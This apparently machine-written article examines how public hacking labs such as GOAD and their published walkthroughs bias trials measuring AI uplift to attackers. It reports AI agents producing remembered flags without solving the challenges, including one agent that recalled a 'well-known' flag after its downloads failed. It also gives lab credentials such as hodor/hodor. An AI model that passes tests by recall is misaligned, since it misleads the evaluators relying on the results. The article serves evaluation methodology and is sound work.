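# Training-data contamination from public hacking labs in trials of AI cyber uplift

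## Uplift trials, practice networks and published solutions

An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people with and without access to an AI model on the same kind of task. In cybersecurity, the task is often to break into a range, an isolated network of machines built to be attacked in training or experiments. AI developers and governments want these trials because they need to know how much a model would help a real attacker. However, many ranges are public, and so are their solutions, in step-by-step guides called walkthroughs. A model may have memorised a walkthrough in training, or may find one on the web during the trial. If the walkthrough changes the trial's result, the trial is contaminated, and the result is a poor guide to what would happen on a network with no published solution.

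### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit participants and divide them, preferably at random, into an AI arm, which may use the model under study, and a control arm, which may not. Everyone attacks the same range, or identical copies of it, under the same time limit. The measured uplift is the AI arm's success rate minus the control arm's, in percentage points. If 12 of 20 people in the AI arm succeed and 7 of 20 in the control arm, the rates are 60% and 35% and the uplift is 25 points.

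Some risk modellers measure uplift as a ratio rather than a difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability of a successful attack with AI divided by the probability without it, which in the example is about 1.7. The choice of measure matters most when success is rare. A rise from 2% to 6% triples an attacker's chances but adds only four percentage points.

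The most demanding measure of success is completing the whole attack chain, the sequence of steps from first access to the final goal. Because each step depends on earlier ones, small advantages compound. Suppose a chain has five steps and a control participant has an 80% chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing is 0.8 to the fifth power, about 33%. If the model raises the chance at each step to 90%, the chance of finishing is 59%, so a gain of ten percentage points per step becomes a gain of 26 points for the chain. On a hard range, though, every participant in both arms may fail to finish, and the measured uplift is then zero however much the model helped along the way. Researchers can avoid this by counting the stages each participant completes. They can also record the time taken, but participants who never finish have no finishing time.

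An uplift trial needs a control arm to measure how much an AI tool helps. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a researcher with a background in systems engineering and no hacking experience who used an AI tool to attempt capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), exercises that a player solves by finding a secret string. The novice solved four of five, and the study compared the times and numbers of attempts with those of human competitors. No comparable novice tried the same challenges without the tool, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the success.

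Biology researchers have faced the same design questions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends observing participants directly, recording each person's demographics as far as ethics rules permit, and favoring larger studies, but it acknowledges that a truly representative sample is probably unachievable. In a cyber trial, the background to record is surely hacking experience, including any experience with the lab used as the target.

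The main reason to use a whole network, rather than a cheaper set of small puzzles, is that intruders do not solve puzzles one at a time. They have to look around, decide which of many leads to follow, carry a stolen password from one machine to the next and recover from dead ends. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers on AI agents that do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They concluded that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate what an AI system can do in the real world, and they listed multi-stage attacks among the field's open problems. A trial meant to inform judgements about real attacks therefore needs a target that behaves somewhat like a company's network.

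### Active Directory and GOAD

In most large organisations that run Windows, that network is built around Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, machines and permissions. When an employee logs in, a server called a domain controller checks the password and determines which files and machines the employee may use. A domain is a group of accounts and machines managed together. A forest is one or more domains that share a directory and trust one another. Administrators can also set up trusts between forests so that users in one can reach resources in another. An attacker who gains a domain administrator's account controls every machine in the domain, and may be able to reach that account from even the most junior employee's by exploiting a chain of small misconfigurations.

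The best-known public lab of this kind is GOAD, short for Game of Active Directory, which the security company Orange Cyberdefense publishes for free. Cyril Servières, a penetration tester there who writes as Mayfly, created it and maintains it mainly in his personal time. Servières told Help Net Security, in *GOAD*, that the need for a test lab became urgent when a serious Windows flaw named Zerologon was disclosed, and that new colleagues also needed somewhere to train. Teachers in Australia and Brazil have since used it in their classes, and testers use it to prepare for professional certificates. By 2026 the project had 7,946 stars on GitHub, according to *Game of Active Directory*, its entry in OWASP's registry of deliberately vulnerable software.

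The full lab has five Windows machines in two forests and three domains, according to *GOAD (Game Of Active Directory)*, Orange Cyberdefense's GitHub page for the project. Smaller variants have two, three or four machines. The names come from *Game of Thrones*. The README file for version 2, also titled *GOAD (Game Of Active Directory)*, lists the machines as kingslanding, winterfell, castelblack, meereen and braavos. One forest holds the domain sevenkingdoms.local and its subdomain north.sevenkingdoms.local, and the other holds essos.local. The accounts are named after 27 characters, including arya.stark and khal.drogo.

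Servières planted weaknesses throughout the lab. Mayfly277's announcement of version 2, *Game Of Active Directory v2*, lists about thirty techniques that people can practise there. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) lists some of the weaknesses in the present version: reused passwords, accounts with dangerous permissions over other accounts, linked databases with too much trust between them, badly configured certificate templates, and a trust between the forests with some protections switched off. There are many routes to full control. Orange Cyberdefense warns in the project's documentation that anyone who treats the main lab as a puzzle will find it "too easy due to the number of vulns", and recommends a sister lab, Ninja Hacker Academy, to those who want a challenge.

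GOAD is a hard case for an uplift trial because its author has documented it so completely. Software builds the lab from public configuration files, which must therefore contain the accounts and their passwords. Ludus' *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)*, a guide to installing the sister lab, passes on a request that players not cheat by looking up the passwords and flags in those files. The version 2 README lists the accounts and the weakness attached to each, and its troubleshooting section includes an error message that shows the password for the Lord Varys account.

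Walkthroughs of the lab are also public. Mayfly277 meant to end a blog series on attacking it with the twelfth part, but had more techniques to show and wrote a thirteenth. The later parts cover permissions, delegation (a feature that lets one service act on a user's behalf) and moving from one forest to the other. Other people have published their own, including daviosardinha, whose *GOAD* offers a "comprehensive walkthrough" and credits Mayfly for the environment. Servières built GOAD to teach, and the solutions are part of the teaching, so publishing them is neither a leak nor a breach of anyone's rules.

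### Commercial and community labs

Other labs handle their solutions differently, and the rules bear directly on how likely it is that a model has seen the answers.

Hack The Box is a commercial platform whose members attack hosted machines for points and rankings. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 1 April, bars members from sharing solutions, flags, write-ups or hints for active content. They may publish all of these for retired content, which the company defines as content that no longer counts towards season points or active rankings. Retired content also includes the Starting Point machines, the lowest tier of the company's course modules, and five small multi-machine labs for which the platform carries an official write-up. Exam content stays secret permanently, and labs reserved for business customers must stay inside the customer's organisation regardless of age.

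TryHackMe, which organises its exercises into "rooms", makes the same distinction. Its policy, which took effect on 28 August (TryHackMe, 2026), forbids sharing walkthroughs, flags and room-specific exploit code for active content, including in group chats and code repositories. Members may publish write-ups of content that the company has marked as retired, and must treat anything unmarked as active. In *The room review process*, the company also says that it would prefer new rooms submitted for public release to have no public write-ups, videos or livestreams yet.

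VulnHub, a free catalogue of vulnerable machines for download, takes the opposite view and has no period of secrecy. In VulnHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the maintainers explain that they offer walkthroughs to help beginners start, to nudge people who are stuck and to let others compare methods, and they invite readers to send in more. They add that people who cheat are "only 'cheating'" themselves, which is also why the site keeps no rankings. OffSec, the training company behind the site, has said it hopes the community will keep supplying solutions.

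The free platform pwn.college, which Arizona State University uses to grade its students, relies on an honour system. In its *Ground Rules*, the staff ask people not to post solutions but admit that "we can't stop you".

That admission applies to the commercial platforms too. Hack The Box can close a member's account, but it cannot remove a solution from every blog and chat log that has a copy. An active label is decent evidence that solutions are scarce, but not proof that none exist. Trial designers should assume that walkthroughs exist for a popular retired machine. The retirement date is also worth recording. If a machine retired after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data contains little or nothing), the model probably never saw a permitted write-up in training, but anyone with a browser can still find one.

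Both companies also have rules about AI that trial designers could easily overlook. Hack The Box forbids using its challenges or write-ups to train, evaluate or benchmark an AI system unless a service agreement expressly authorises it. TryHackMe has a similar ban. It lets learners ask an AI assistant to explain a concept, but not hand their account to an agent. Because an uplift trial evaluates a model, a team that wants to run one on either platform should get written permission first.

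### Why trial designers choose public labs

A major reason to use GOAD despite these drawbacks, rather than build a new network, is that it saves time and money. A realistic Active Directory network takes a specialist a long time to design and debug, and Servières spent months on version 2 of GOAD alone. GOAD is free, needs only a powerful computer with about 115 gigabytes of disk space, and runs on free evaluation copies of Windows that last 180 days.

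A public lab also has a known difficulty. Thousands of people have attacked it, so the designer can be confident that it works and can be solved, and knows roughly what skills it requires. With a new range, the designer risks discovering halfway through the trial that a broken setting has made a step impossible, or that the range is so easy that both arms finish early.

Public labs also make experiments easier to replicate. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) had language models attack GOAD without human help, and the paper's replication report (2026) names the exact revision of the code from which others can rebuild the network. Researchers can't share finished machines because the Windows licences expire, and one Microsoft database tool had to be removed from the installation script because it was no longer on the company's site. Even so, others can get very close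 to the original target, which most experiments on private networks don't allow. Researchers also choose labs because earlier studies used them. *PentestJudge* (2025) tested AI agents on a privately hosted copy of GOAD, citing earlier work that had found the lab suitable for such tests, though the lab's contents remain public. Human uplift trials have also used public labs.

### How solutions reach a model

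Published solutions most obviously enter a model through web crawls. Developers train language models on enormous collections of web pages, and Mayfly's blog, the third-party guides and the write-ups of retired machines are ordinary public pages. Code repositories are a second route, and possibly the more important one for GOAD, because its configuration files contain the accounts and passwords in machine-readable form. Many users have also copied the whole project into their own GitHub accounts. Models tend to memorise text better the more often it recurs in training, and filtering out the original repository would not remove these copies.

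Some developers deliberately train models on published solutions. One model listed by He and colleagues, Cipher, was trained on 300 write-ups of Hack The Box machines; with 7 billion parameters, it matched a general model ten times its size. Zhuo and colleagues, in *Cyber-Zero* (2025), used a language model to turn public CTF write-ups into simulated hacking sessions, then trained other models on the results. Scores on three CTF benchmarks rose by up to 13.1 percentage points, and their best model had 32 billion parameters. Gains of that size are a good reason to expect more such training, regardless of the platforms' policies. He and colleagues also found that developers now train models on CTF platforms, where a model attacks a challenge repeatedly and learns from each success. A model trained this way could become familiar with a particular lab without being trained on any text about it.

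Given this evidence, the designer of a trial on GOAD should not assume that a model is unfamiliar with the lab. The evidence does not show that a given model has memorised a given lab, because a model can retain almost nothing from a page in its training data, and developers seldom publish what they trained on.

### Recall, lookup and technique knowledge

Some of what a model has learned from walkthroughs should not count as contamination. In GOAD, for example, the password for the account hodor is also "hodor". Suppose a participant in the AI arm has reached the network but has no account yet, and asks the model how to get one.

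If the model proposes the login for hodor before anything on the network has displayed that name, it is relying on recall of a detail of this lab that it memorised in training. If the participant, or a model with a browser, searches the web for "winterfell" and "sevenkingdoms", opens a walkthrough and copies the login from it, that is lookup. If the model instead suggests finding out which account names the network reveals and checking whether any of those accounts has its name as its password, that is technique knowledge, which also leads to hodor after a little more work.

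The participant ends up with the same account each time, so a score sheet that records only "first account obtained" will show no difference. Only the last piece of advice would help on a real company's network, because careless passwords are common there, while the hodor login is lab-specific knowledge that applies only to GOAD.

Happe and Cito considered the first of these cases when they discussed contamination in their own experiment. They expected that a model that had learned about GOAD in training would use one of the lab's well-known passwords to skip the initial attacks. They had also noticed in preliminary tests that OpenAI's models already contained enough knowledge of penetration testing that no extra material was needed. They rightly treated this as an advantage, since a real attacker would get the same sort of knowledge from the model.

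A model may well have learned how to abuse account permissions from the eleventh part of Mayfly's series. If it can do the same on a network it has never encountered, that is still technique knowledge, as it would be for a student who learned from the same page. People can have lab-specific knowledge too. Participants in the control arm can search for "winterfell" as easily as anyone else, and participants in either arm may have practised on GOAD while studying for a certificate.

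## How a published solution changes the measured uplift

Hardly any real organisation's network has a published walkthrough. A government that wants to know how much a model would help an attacker therefore needs to know the uplift on a network without one. Let *a* and *c* be the success rates that the AI and control arms would have on such a network. The true uplift is *a* − *c*. A trial on GOAD instead measures the uplift on GOAD, which can be very different.

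Both rates partly reflect what people and models know about attacking networks in general. They also depend on what the control arm may use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials, and found that some trials allow the control arm only basic web search while others allow human experts or other software. In trials that address questions about attackers, the control arm should usually have the web, because attackers have it. Without it, *c* is lower, and the trial measures the model's advantage over a person with no internet connection.

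No single range gives *a* and *c* exactly, because networks differ. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one attack path doesn't rule out uplift on unstudied paths. Still, an unpublished target is at least the right kind of sample. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a live hacking contest on 17 new challenges, written partly so that no write-ups would exist. This avoided contamination, but the contest did not measure uplift because all 41 people they studied had an AI assistant.

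### Why a trial differs from a benchmark

A published walkthrough can bias the result of an uplift trial in either direction, because that result is a difference between two groups of people. The walkthrough raises the measured uplift if it helps the AI arm and lowers it if it helps the control arm. Without more information, nobody can tell whether the result is too high or too low. On a benchmark, a model attempts the tasks alone, so a leaked solution can normally only raise its score. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) therefore recommends treating results on public benchmarks as an upper bound, but that advice does not carry over to uplift trials.

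Medical researchers use the word "contamination" differently. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* (Magill, Knight et al., 2019) defines it as the control arm receiving the treatment. In the 23 mental health trials that measured this as a yes or no, a median of 13% of control participants had received the treatment. In a cyber trial, the equivalent is a control participant secretly using a model. If 13% of the control arm did so and benefited as much as the AI arm, a true uplift of 15 points would be measured as about 13. This kind of contamination shrinks the measured uplift, but a published solution can either shrink or exaggerate it.

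### The bias formula

Some participants would succeed even on an unpublished network, and a walkthrough can't improve on a success. It matters for the people who would have failed. Let *r* be the share of would-be failures in the AI arm that the published solution turns into successes, and *s* the same share in the control arm. The arithmetic is the same whether the route is recall, lookup or earlier practice on the lab. Then:

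Measured uplift = [*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*] − [*c* + (1 − *c*)*s*]

Subtracting the true uplift, *a* − *c*, leaves the bias:

Bias = (1 − *a*)*r* − (1 − *c*)*s*

In this invented example, each arm has 40 people, *a* is 0.25 and *c* is 0.10, so the true uplift is 15 percentage points. For simplicity, *c* stays at 0.10 whether or not the control arm has web access.

| Invented case | *r* | *s* | AI arm | Control arm | Measured uplift |
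|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No published solution | 0 | 0 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 15 points |
| Model recalls the solution, control arm has no web | 0.4 | 0 | 22 of 40 (55%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 45 points |
| Both arms have the web and use it equally well | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 7.5 points |
| Both arms have the web, and the model makes the walkthrough easier to follow | 0.6 | 0.5 | 28 of 40 (70%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 15 points |
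| Control arm searches the web, AI arm relies on a model that recalls little | 0.2 | 0.5 | 16 of 40 (40%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | −15 points |

When the model recalls the solution and the control arm has no web access, 12 of the 30 would-be failures in the AI arm become successes, while the control arm's results don't change. This makes the measured uplift three times the true uplift. Recall can also produce measured uplift when the true uplift is zero. If both arms would have succeeded 10% of the time on an unpublished network, the same values of *r* and *s* would give a measured uplift of 36 points.

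When both arms have the web and *r* equals *s*, the measured uplift is (1 − *r*) times the true uplift, here half. The uplift shrinks even though the walkthrough is equally available to both arms, because the control arm has more would-be failures. The same rate therefore adds 18 successes there and only 15 in the AI arm. The same algebra applies to drug trials in which a questionnaire wrongly counts some patients as having responded to treatment. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021) showed in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* that if this error rate is the same in both arms, and the questionnaire misses no real responders, the difference between the arms shrinks in proportion to the error rate.

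The bias is zero when nobody uses a published solution, or when the solution raises both arms' success rates by the same number of percentage points. If the model gives any true uplift, the second condition requires *r* to be larger than *s*, because the AI arm has fewer failures that the solution could turn into successes. With these invented rates, *r* must be 1.2 times *s*. That could easily happen by accident, because a model can explain a confusing walkthrough and fix the commands in it. The measured uplift would then be correct and the trial would appear sound, even though nearly two thirds of the AI arm's successes came from the walkthrough.

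A result of −15 points would suggest that the model makes attackers worse, when in fact it helps them. This is plausible because people who have a model may stop searching the web. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 novices AI models and web access, and 76 others only web access, for eight weeks of laboratory work. The group with models did fewer web searches. In a trial that uses a public hacking lab, participants with a model may likewise skip searches that might have led them to the walkthrough.

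Another biology trial comes close to showing deflation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models beat novices without them on seven of eight sets of tasks. For the eighth, the researchers gave both arms the published paper on which the task was based. The control arm scored 0.582 and the AI arm 0.534, which were statistically similar. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need to find the right source, the part of the job where a model helps most. The test is not clean, because they also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

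### Rules against walkthroughs

Trials can forbid participants from consulting walkthroughs. If everyone obeys, participants in both arms stop looking up solutions, but the model still has whatever it memorised in training. A participant in the AI arm can then receive a step from the walkthrough without knowing it, because model outputs seldom include the source of a suggestion.

Such a rule can make the trial worse. In the invented trial where both arms have the web, the measured uplift is 7.5 points, which is 7.5 points too low. If every participant obeys the rule, *s* falls to zero. In the AI arm, *r* falls only as far as the share of failures that recall can convert, say 0.4. The measured uplift then rises to 45 points, which is 30 points too high.

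Telling the model to ignore what it remembers is also an unreliable remedy. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that an instruction not to use prior knowledge of a challenge cut an AI agent's solves from 49 to 35 out of 360. The drop suggests that recall contributed to some of the solves, but it does not show that the instruction stopped all recall. The instruction may also have discouraged the agent from using legitimate knowledge of techniques.

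### Why the bias is hard to subtract

If *r* and *s* were known, a designer could work backwards. The true success rate in the AI arm is (measured rate − *r*) / (1 − *r*). For a measured rate of 55% and an *r* of 0.4, this gives (0.55 − 0.4) / 0.6, or 25%.

Nobody can observe *r* directly, because nobody can see which participants would have failed on a different network. The estimated uplift depends heavily on the guess. With the control arm at 10%, guessing 0.3 instead of 0.4 gives a true uplift of about 26 points, and guessing 0.5 gives zero. A guess of 0.6 gives the AI arm a negative success rate, which is impossible. Cappelleri and Chambers had the same problem with real data, where one correction produced a negative number of patients.

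The evidence on AI systems working alone doesn't narrow the range much. *AICrypto* (2025) compared 85 challenges that had official solutions online with 65 that had none, and models did no better on those with solutions, so *r* may sometimes be close to zero. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites an experiment in which web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, with several flags coming from public solutions. If every extra solve had come from a published solution, *r* would have been about 0.13. A designer can't infer from either result what *r* would be for a novice using a chatbot on GOAD.

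Ratios are even less reliable than differences when few people in the control arm succeed. In the invented example, the true ratio is 2.5, but it becomes 5.5 when only the AI arm benefits from recall and about 1.1 when both arms use the web equally well. Cappelleri and Chambers give a real example from a trial of sildenafil (Viagra). Before correction, 48% of patients on the drug and 14% on placebo counted as responders; after correction, 43% and 2% did. The difference rose from 34 to 41 percentage points, while the ratio rose from 3.5 to 18.8. A risk model that multiplies an attacker's chances by such a ratio would be wrong by the same factor.

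### Ceilings and floors

Neither arm's success rate can exceed 100%, which limits the bias in each direction. A published solution can inflate the measured uplift by at most 1 − *a*, the share of the AI arm that would otherwise fail, and deflate it by at most 1 − *c*, the corresponding share of the control arm. Suppose *a* is 0.90 with a strong model and *c* is 0.40, so the true uplift is 50 points. The model's recall of the solution can then add at most 10 points, but lookup by the control arm can remove up to 60. If a walkthrough turns half the failures in each arm into successes, the success rates rise to 95% and 70%, and the measured uplift falls to 25 points.

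This matters more as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models working alone on ranges it built itself. A version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) likewise concluded that the AI systems of April 2026 put attacks within reach of far more people than the language models of 2025 did. If *a* is rising this fast, designers who worry only about a model remembering the lab are focusing on the smaller error, at least in trials where the control arm can search freely.

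A ceiling also makes real differences harder to detect. *The sensitivity of patient-reported outcome measures in surgical and non-surgical care* looked at 129 trials that scored patients on questionnaires with a fixed maximum. Patients who had recovered well bunched near the top, and the chance of detecting a ten-point difference between treatments fell below 20% once average scores passed 80. A trial can need many more participants to compensate. By the standard formula, it needs about 97 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 670 per arm if the difference is between 62.5% and 55%.

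On a very hard range, almost everyone would fail without help, so *a* and *c* are both close to zero and the bias is roughly *r* − *s*. The inflation can therefore be largest on these ranges. A model that has memorized the route through one could produce a measured uplift of 30 or 40 points even if its true uplift was zero. Designers should be suspicious if everyone in the control arm fails a public range that is easy with a model.

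### Stages, scores and finishing times

The number of stages completed and the rate of full completion can give very different results. AISI reported that in an earlier test Claude Mythos Preview finished a 32-step range in three of ten attempts but completed 22 steps on average. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the AI arm and 6.6% of the control arm finished the core sequence of tasks, yet the AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Contamination can affect the two measures by different amounts, and occasionally in opposite directions.

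In the earlier example of a five-step chain, participants have a 90% chance of passing each step in the AI arm and an 80% chance in the control arm. The true uplift in full completion is 26 points, and the AI arm completes 1.0 more steps on average. If the model has memorized a password that gets everyone in the AI arm through the first step, the uplift in completion rises to 33 points and the advantage in steps to 1.4. If it has memorized only the final step, the uplift in completion is again 33 points, but the advantage in steps is only about 1.1. A designer couldn't tell these two cases apart from completion alone, and would hardly notice the second from the average number of steps alone.

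The first case is more likely on GOAD, because using a known password to skip initial access is the shortcut that *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* anticipated. This shortcut would produce an early gain, but real help from the model can do the same. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial by the research organisation RAND, found the strongest uplift for novices on the earliest questions and attributed it to the model giving beginners basic skills and the motivation to continue. On a public lab, someone therefore has to read the transcripts to find out which caused the gain.

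Participants who passed the first step using a password the model remembered from a published solution may be less skilled than those who had to solve that step. If researchers compare success at the second step only among participants who reached it, the AI arm may include more weak participants, which would make the model's help there look smaller than it was. Dividing by everyone who started the trial avoids this distortion, but the early advantage then carries through to every later stage.

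In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an open-ended score to compare 20 pairs of penetration testers, one in each pair with a model and one without. Each valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity. The score still rises after a participant has taken over the main target, so it is less prone to a ceiling. On a lab with a public list of weaknesses, however, it would also reward anyone who worked down the list.

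Finishing time is the trickiest measure, because a walkthrough can speed up people who would have succeeded anyway. The bias formula does not include these people, since their success rate does not change. If everyone in both arms would have finished, the uplift in completion is zero with or without contamination, but contamination can still make one arm look much faster.

A published solution can also make an arm look slower. In another invented example with a ten-hour limit, the 10 people who succeed in the AI arm take five hours on average, and the 4 in the control arm take seven. If 12 more people in the AI arm struggle for most of the day, then get the solution from the model and finish after eight hours, that arm's average among finishers rises to 6.6 hours. Its lead falls from two hours to about 22 minutes, even though the measured uplift in completion triples.

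Hong and colleagues averaged times over everyone, counting people who never finished as having used all the available time. In the invented example, this method reverses the direction of the error, and the AI arm's lead grows from 0.95 hours to 1.55. Researchers who report times should therefore say whom the average includes, and trial designers should not assume that a modest gain in speed means the gain in completion is unaffected by contamination.

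### Whether recall counts as real help

Attackers can read walkthroughs too, and the models they use have memorized the same material. For a large share of that material, recall is part of the help a model gives, and a trial that excludes it will underestimate the danger.

Known flaws in widely used software are the clearest case. A model that has memorised how the Zerologon flaw works can help someone attack any Windows domain controller whose owner has not installed the fix. *PentestEval* (2025) compares the disclosure dates of 208 CVEs (publicly catalogued flaws) with each model's knowledge cutoff, to check whether models do better on flaws that could have appeared in their training data. A benchmark needs that check if it is meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar flaws. In an uplift trial, however, better performance on old flaws should count towards *a*, provided that real networks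 still contain them.

The same goes for common misconfigurations. In AISI's case study *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks testing whether models could find mistakes in the institute's own cloud systems. Presumably no walkthrough of those systems existed, so a model would have to apply techniques it had learned elsewhere. An attacker would benefit from that knowledge too.

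Designers should therefore not try to remove contamination by filling a range with flaws that nobody has seen. The model couldn't then use knowledge that works against ordinary companies, and the measured uplift would probably be too low. One researcher, speaking to Paskov and colleagues about cyber trials, asked "who cares about the uplift that's given" if the lab isn't realistic.

The argument fails for facts that are true of only one lab. *Reveree* (2026) describes a test in which models saw only the descriptions of challenges from picoCTF, a contest for school students, and had to produce the flags. Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of the challenges without the files needed to work it out. Those flags are useless against any other target, just as the login for hodor is useless outside GOAD.

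A remembered route is a less obvious example, because every technique along it may also work on other networks. If a model remembers which machine in GOAD leads to the second forest, the participant doesn't have to work out which leads to follow. The model couldn't give that help with a company network it has never seen. Testing that search is one of the main reasons to use a whole network, so this kind of recall undermines the trial even when the participant carries out each attack competently.

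Real targets do have public information of their own, such as staff lists on company websites and employee passwords in leaks, and finding it is a normal part of an attack. But a leaked password reveals much less than a complete solution, and it concerns the company under attack, not a lab that thousands of people have already solved. A designer who wants to include this kind of search can invent a staff page and a partial password leak for an unpublished range. Both arms could then search for them, and whatever they found would count towards *a* and *c*.

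## Testing whether a model already knows a lab

Designers can test whether a model already knows a lab, although nobody can directly observe how many failures a published solution would turn into successes. They can list what is public and when it appeared, question the model without tools, search the logs for actions that nothing seen up to that point could justify, and compare success on published and unpublished challenges. Each check can produce evidence of contamination, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that there was none, for a different reason in each case.

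### Listing and dating what is public

The inventory for GOAD starts with the configuration files, the README and the walkthroughs. Logs of AI agents attacking the lab are easier to miss. The replication report for *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* points readers to the complete logs of its GOAD runs, on GitHub and in a separate archive. Each log records every prompt, every command and its output, so the log of a successful attack is also a walkthrough that includes the passwords. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Cochise*, released more GOAD logs from newer models, so that researchers without a powerful enough computer to run the lab could still study how agents behave. That is a good reason to publish, but each round of GOAD experiments adds to the text that later models may train on.

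Research papers also reveal details of the lab. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, from October 2026, prints the lab's network addresses and domains and the username and password of one account. It labels the server at the first address "Winterfell", whereas *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* puts Winterfell at the second. Discrepancies like this can help trace where a model's answers come from, because a model that repeats a detail found in only one source was probably trained on that source or a copy of it.

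The inventory should also cover the prompts and software supplied with the model. The tool in the October 2026 paper comes with 22 written guides to Active Directory attacks and seven playbooks for longer attack chains. General guides like these are technique knowledge, but a designer should check that they contain no account names or routes from the lab. In the paper's comparison tests without the tool, the prompt named GOAD as the target. A trial prompt shouldn't name the lab, because the name alone may trigger recall.

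Each item then needs a date to compare with the model's knowledge cutoff. *CTFusion* gives the developers' stated cutoffs for the three models it tested: April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 for GPT-4.1 and early 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The public benchmark it used contains challenges from 2017 to 2023, so all three models could have seen solutions to any of them. Dates can also show that a model hasn't seen an item. According to the log file names, the first six runs in the 2025 GOAD study took place on 28 and 29 January 2025. The study used a version of OpenAI's o1 dated December 2024, which can't have trained on those logs, although a model released in 2026 could have.

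GOAD keeps changing, so the designer should record the exact revision used in the trial, as the replication report does. The repository's history then shows when the maintainer added each planted weakness. If that was after the model's training cutoff, the model can't have memorised the weakness from the configuration files, although it may know the technique well.

Part of the search can be automated. For 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography, *AICrypto* retrieved the top ten web results for each and measured how many five-word sequences they shared with the question. The median overlap was zero, and 12 questions had an overlap above 30%. The researchers had already rewritten every question to reduce copying, so the low figures are unsurprising. A designer could run a similar search on a lab's account names, file names and planted documents. This search would miss private repositories,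 chat channels and anything outside the top ten results.

An inventory shows only that a model could have learned about a lab. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on Tr0ll, a practice machine with public walkthroughs. At one point, the password is the name of a file. Kimi found the file but tried its decoy contents as the password, then spent about ten rounds guessing. Any walkthrough presumably gives this trick away, so if Kimi was trained on one, it had not retained that detail.

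If a lab was published entirely after a model's training cutoff, the model can't recall it from training, but this holds only if the developer stated the cutoff accurately. A model with web access could still look the lab up during the trial.

### Questioning the model without tools

The second check is to ask the model about the lab with web search and other tools switched off, so that any correct answer must come from training or from a guess. The questions should be about details specific to the lab. For GOAD, a designer could ask which server belongs to which forest, which account can change another account's permissions, or which file on a shared drive contains a password. A correct answer about how to exploit a badly configured certificate template wouldn't show that the model had trained on material about GOAD, because it could have learned that elsewhere.

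A model can guess many details of GOAD from its theme, so a correct answer may not show that the lab was in its training data. In the 2025 GOAD study, the model identified the usernames as coming from *Game of Thrones* and proposed matching passwords, such as "BreakerOfChains2022" for Daenerys Targaryen. From the books alone, a model could name several of the lab's accounts and perhaps guess that Hodor's password is "hodor". Some models will also answer confidently about a lab that doesn't exist.

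Invented labs measure both problems. The designer makes up several labs, each themed on a different well-known story, with account names, passwords and weaknesses in the style of the real one. The model answers the same kinds of questions about the real and invented labs. Suppose each lab has 20 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A model guessing at random would get about five right. If the model gets 12 right for GOAD and between four and seven for each of five invented labs, it has very probably learned about GOAD in training. If it also gets 12 right for the invented labs, the questions are too easy to guess. Putting the GOAD questions to a few people who know the books but have never used the lab also helps.

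A designer should ask about the lab in more than one way. Some questions can name it. Others can show the model only what a participant would see early in the trial, such as a list of host names, and ask what the network is and what is likely to be on it. These questions are closer to the trial. A model that replies "this is GOAD" has recognised the target, which matters even if it remembers nothing else, because a participant who learns the lab's name can search for it.

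A model may fail these questions even if it has memorized the lab, most simply because it refuses to answer. Anthropic's restrictions on risky cybersecurity work interrupted some of Lovelace and colleagues' early runs until the company approved their access. A refusal to give a password doesn't show whether the model has memorized it, so refusals should count as missing answers rather than wrong ones.

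A test can also miss a memorised password by chance. If a model produces the password one time in ten, a designer who asks once has a 90% chance of missing it. Asking 20 times gives about an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. In an uplift trial, dozens of participants may put similar questions to the model over many hours, so it has many opportunities to produce even something it recalls only rarely.

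Whether a model recalls a lab can also depend on the situation. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* describes a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro repeatedly tried and failed to download the program it was supposed to analyse. It then wrote that the challenge was "well-known" and produced the correct flag without running the program. The model used its memory only after the downloads had failed, and a short list of questions would not recreate that situation. A model may also correctly continue familiar command output even though it can't answer a direct question about a fact in that output.

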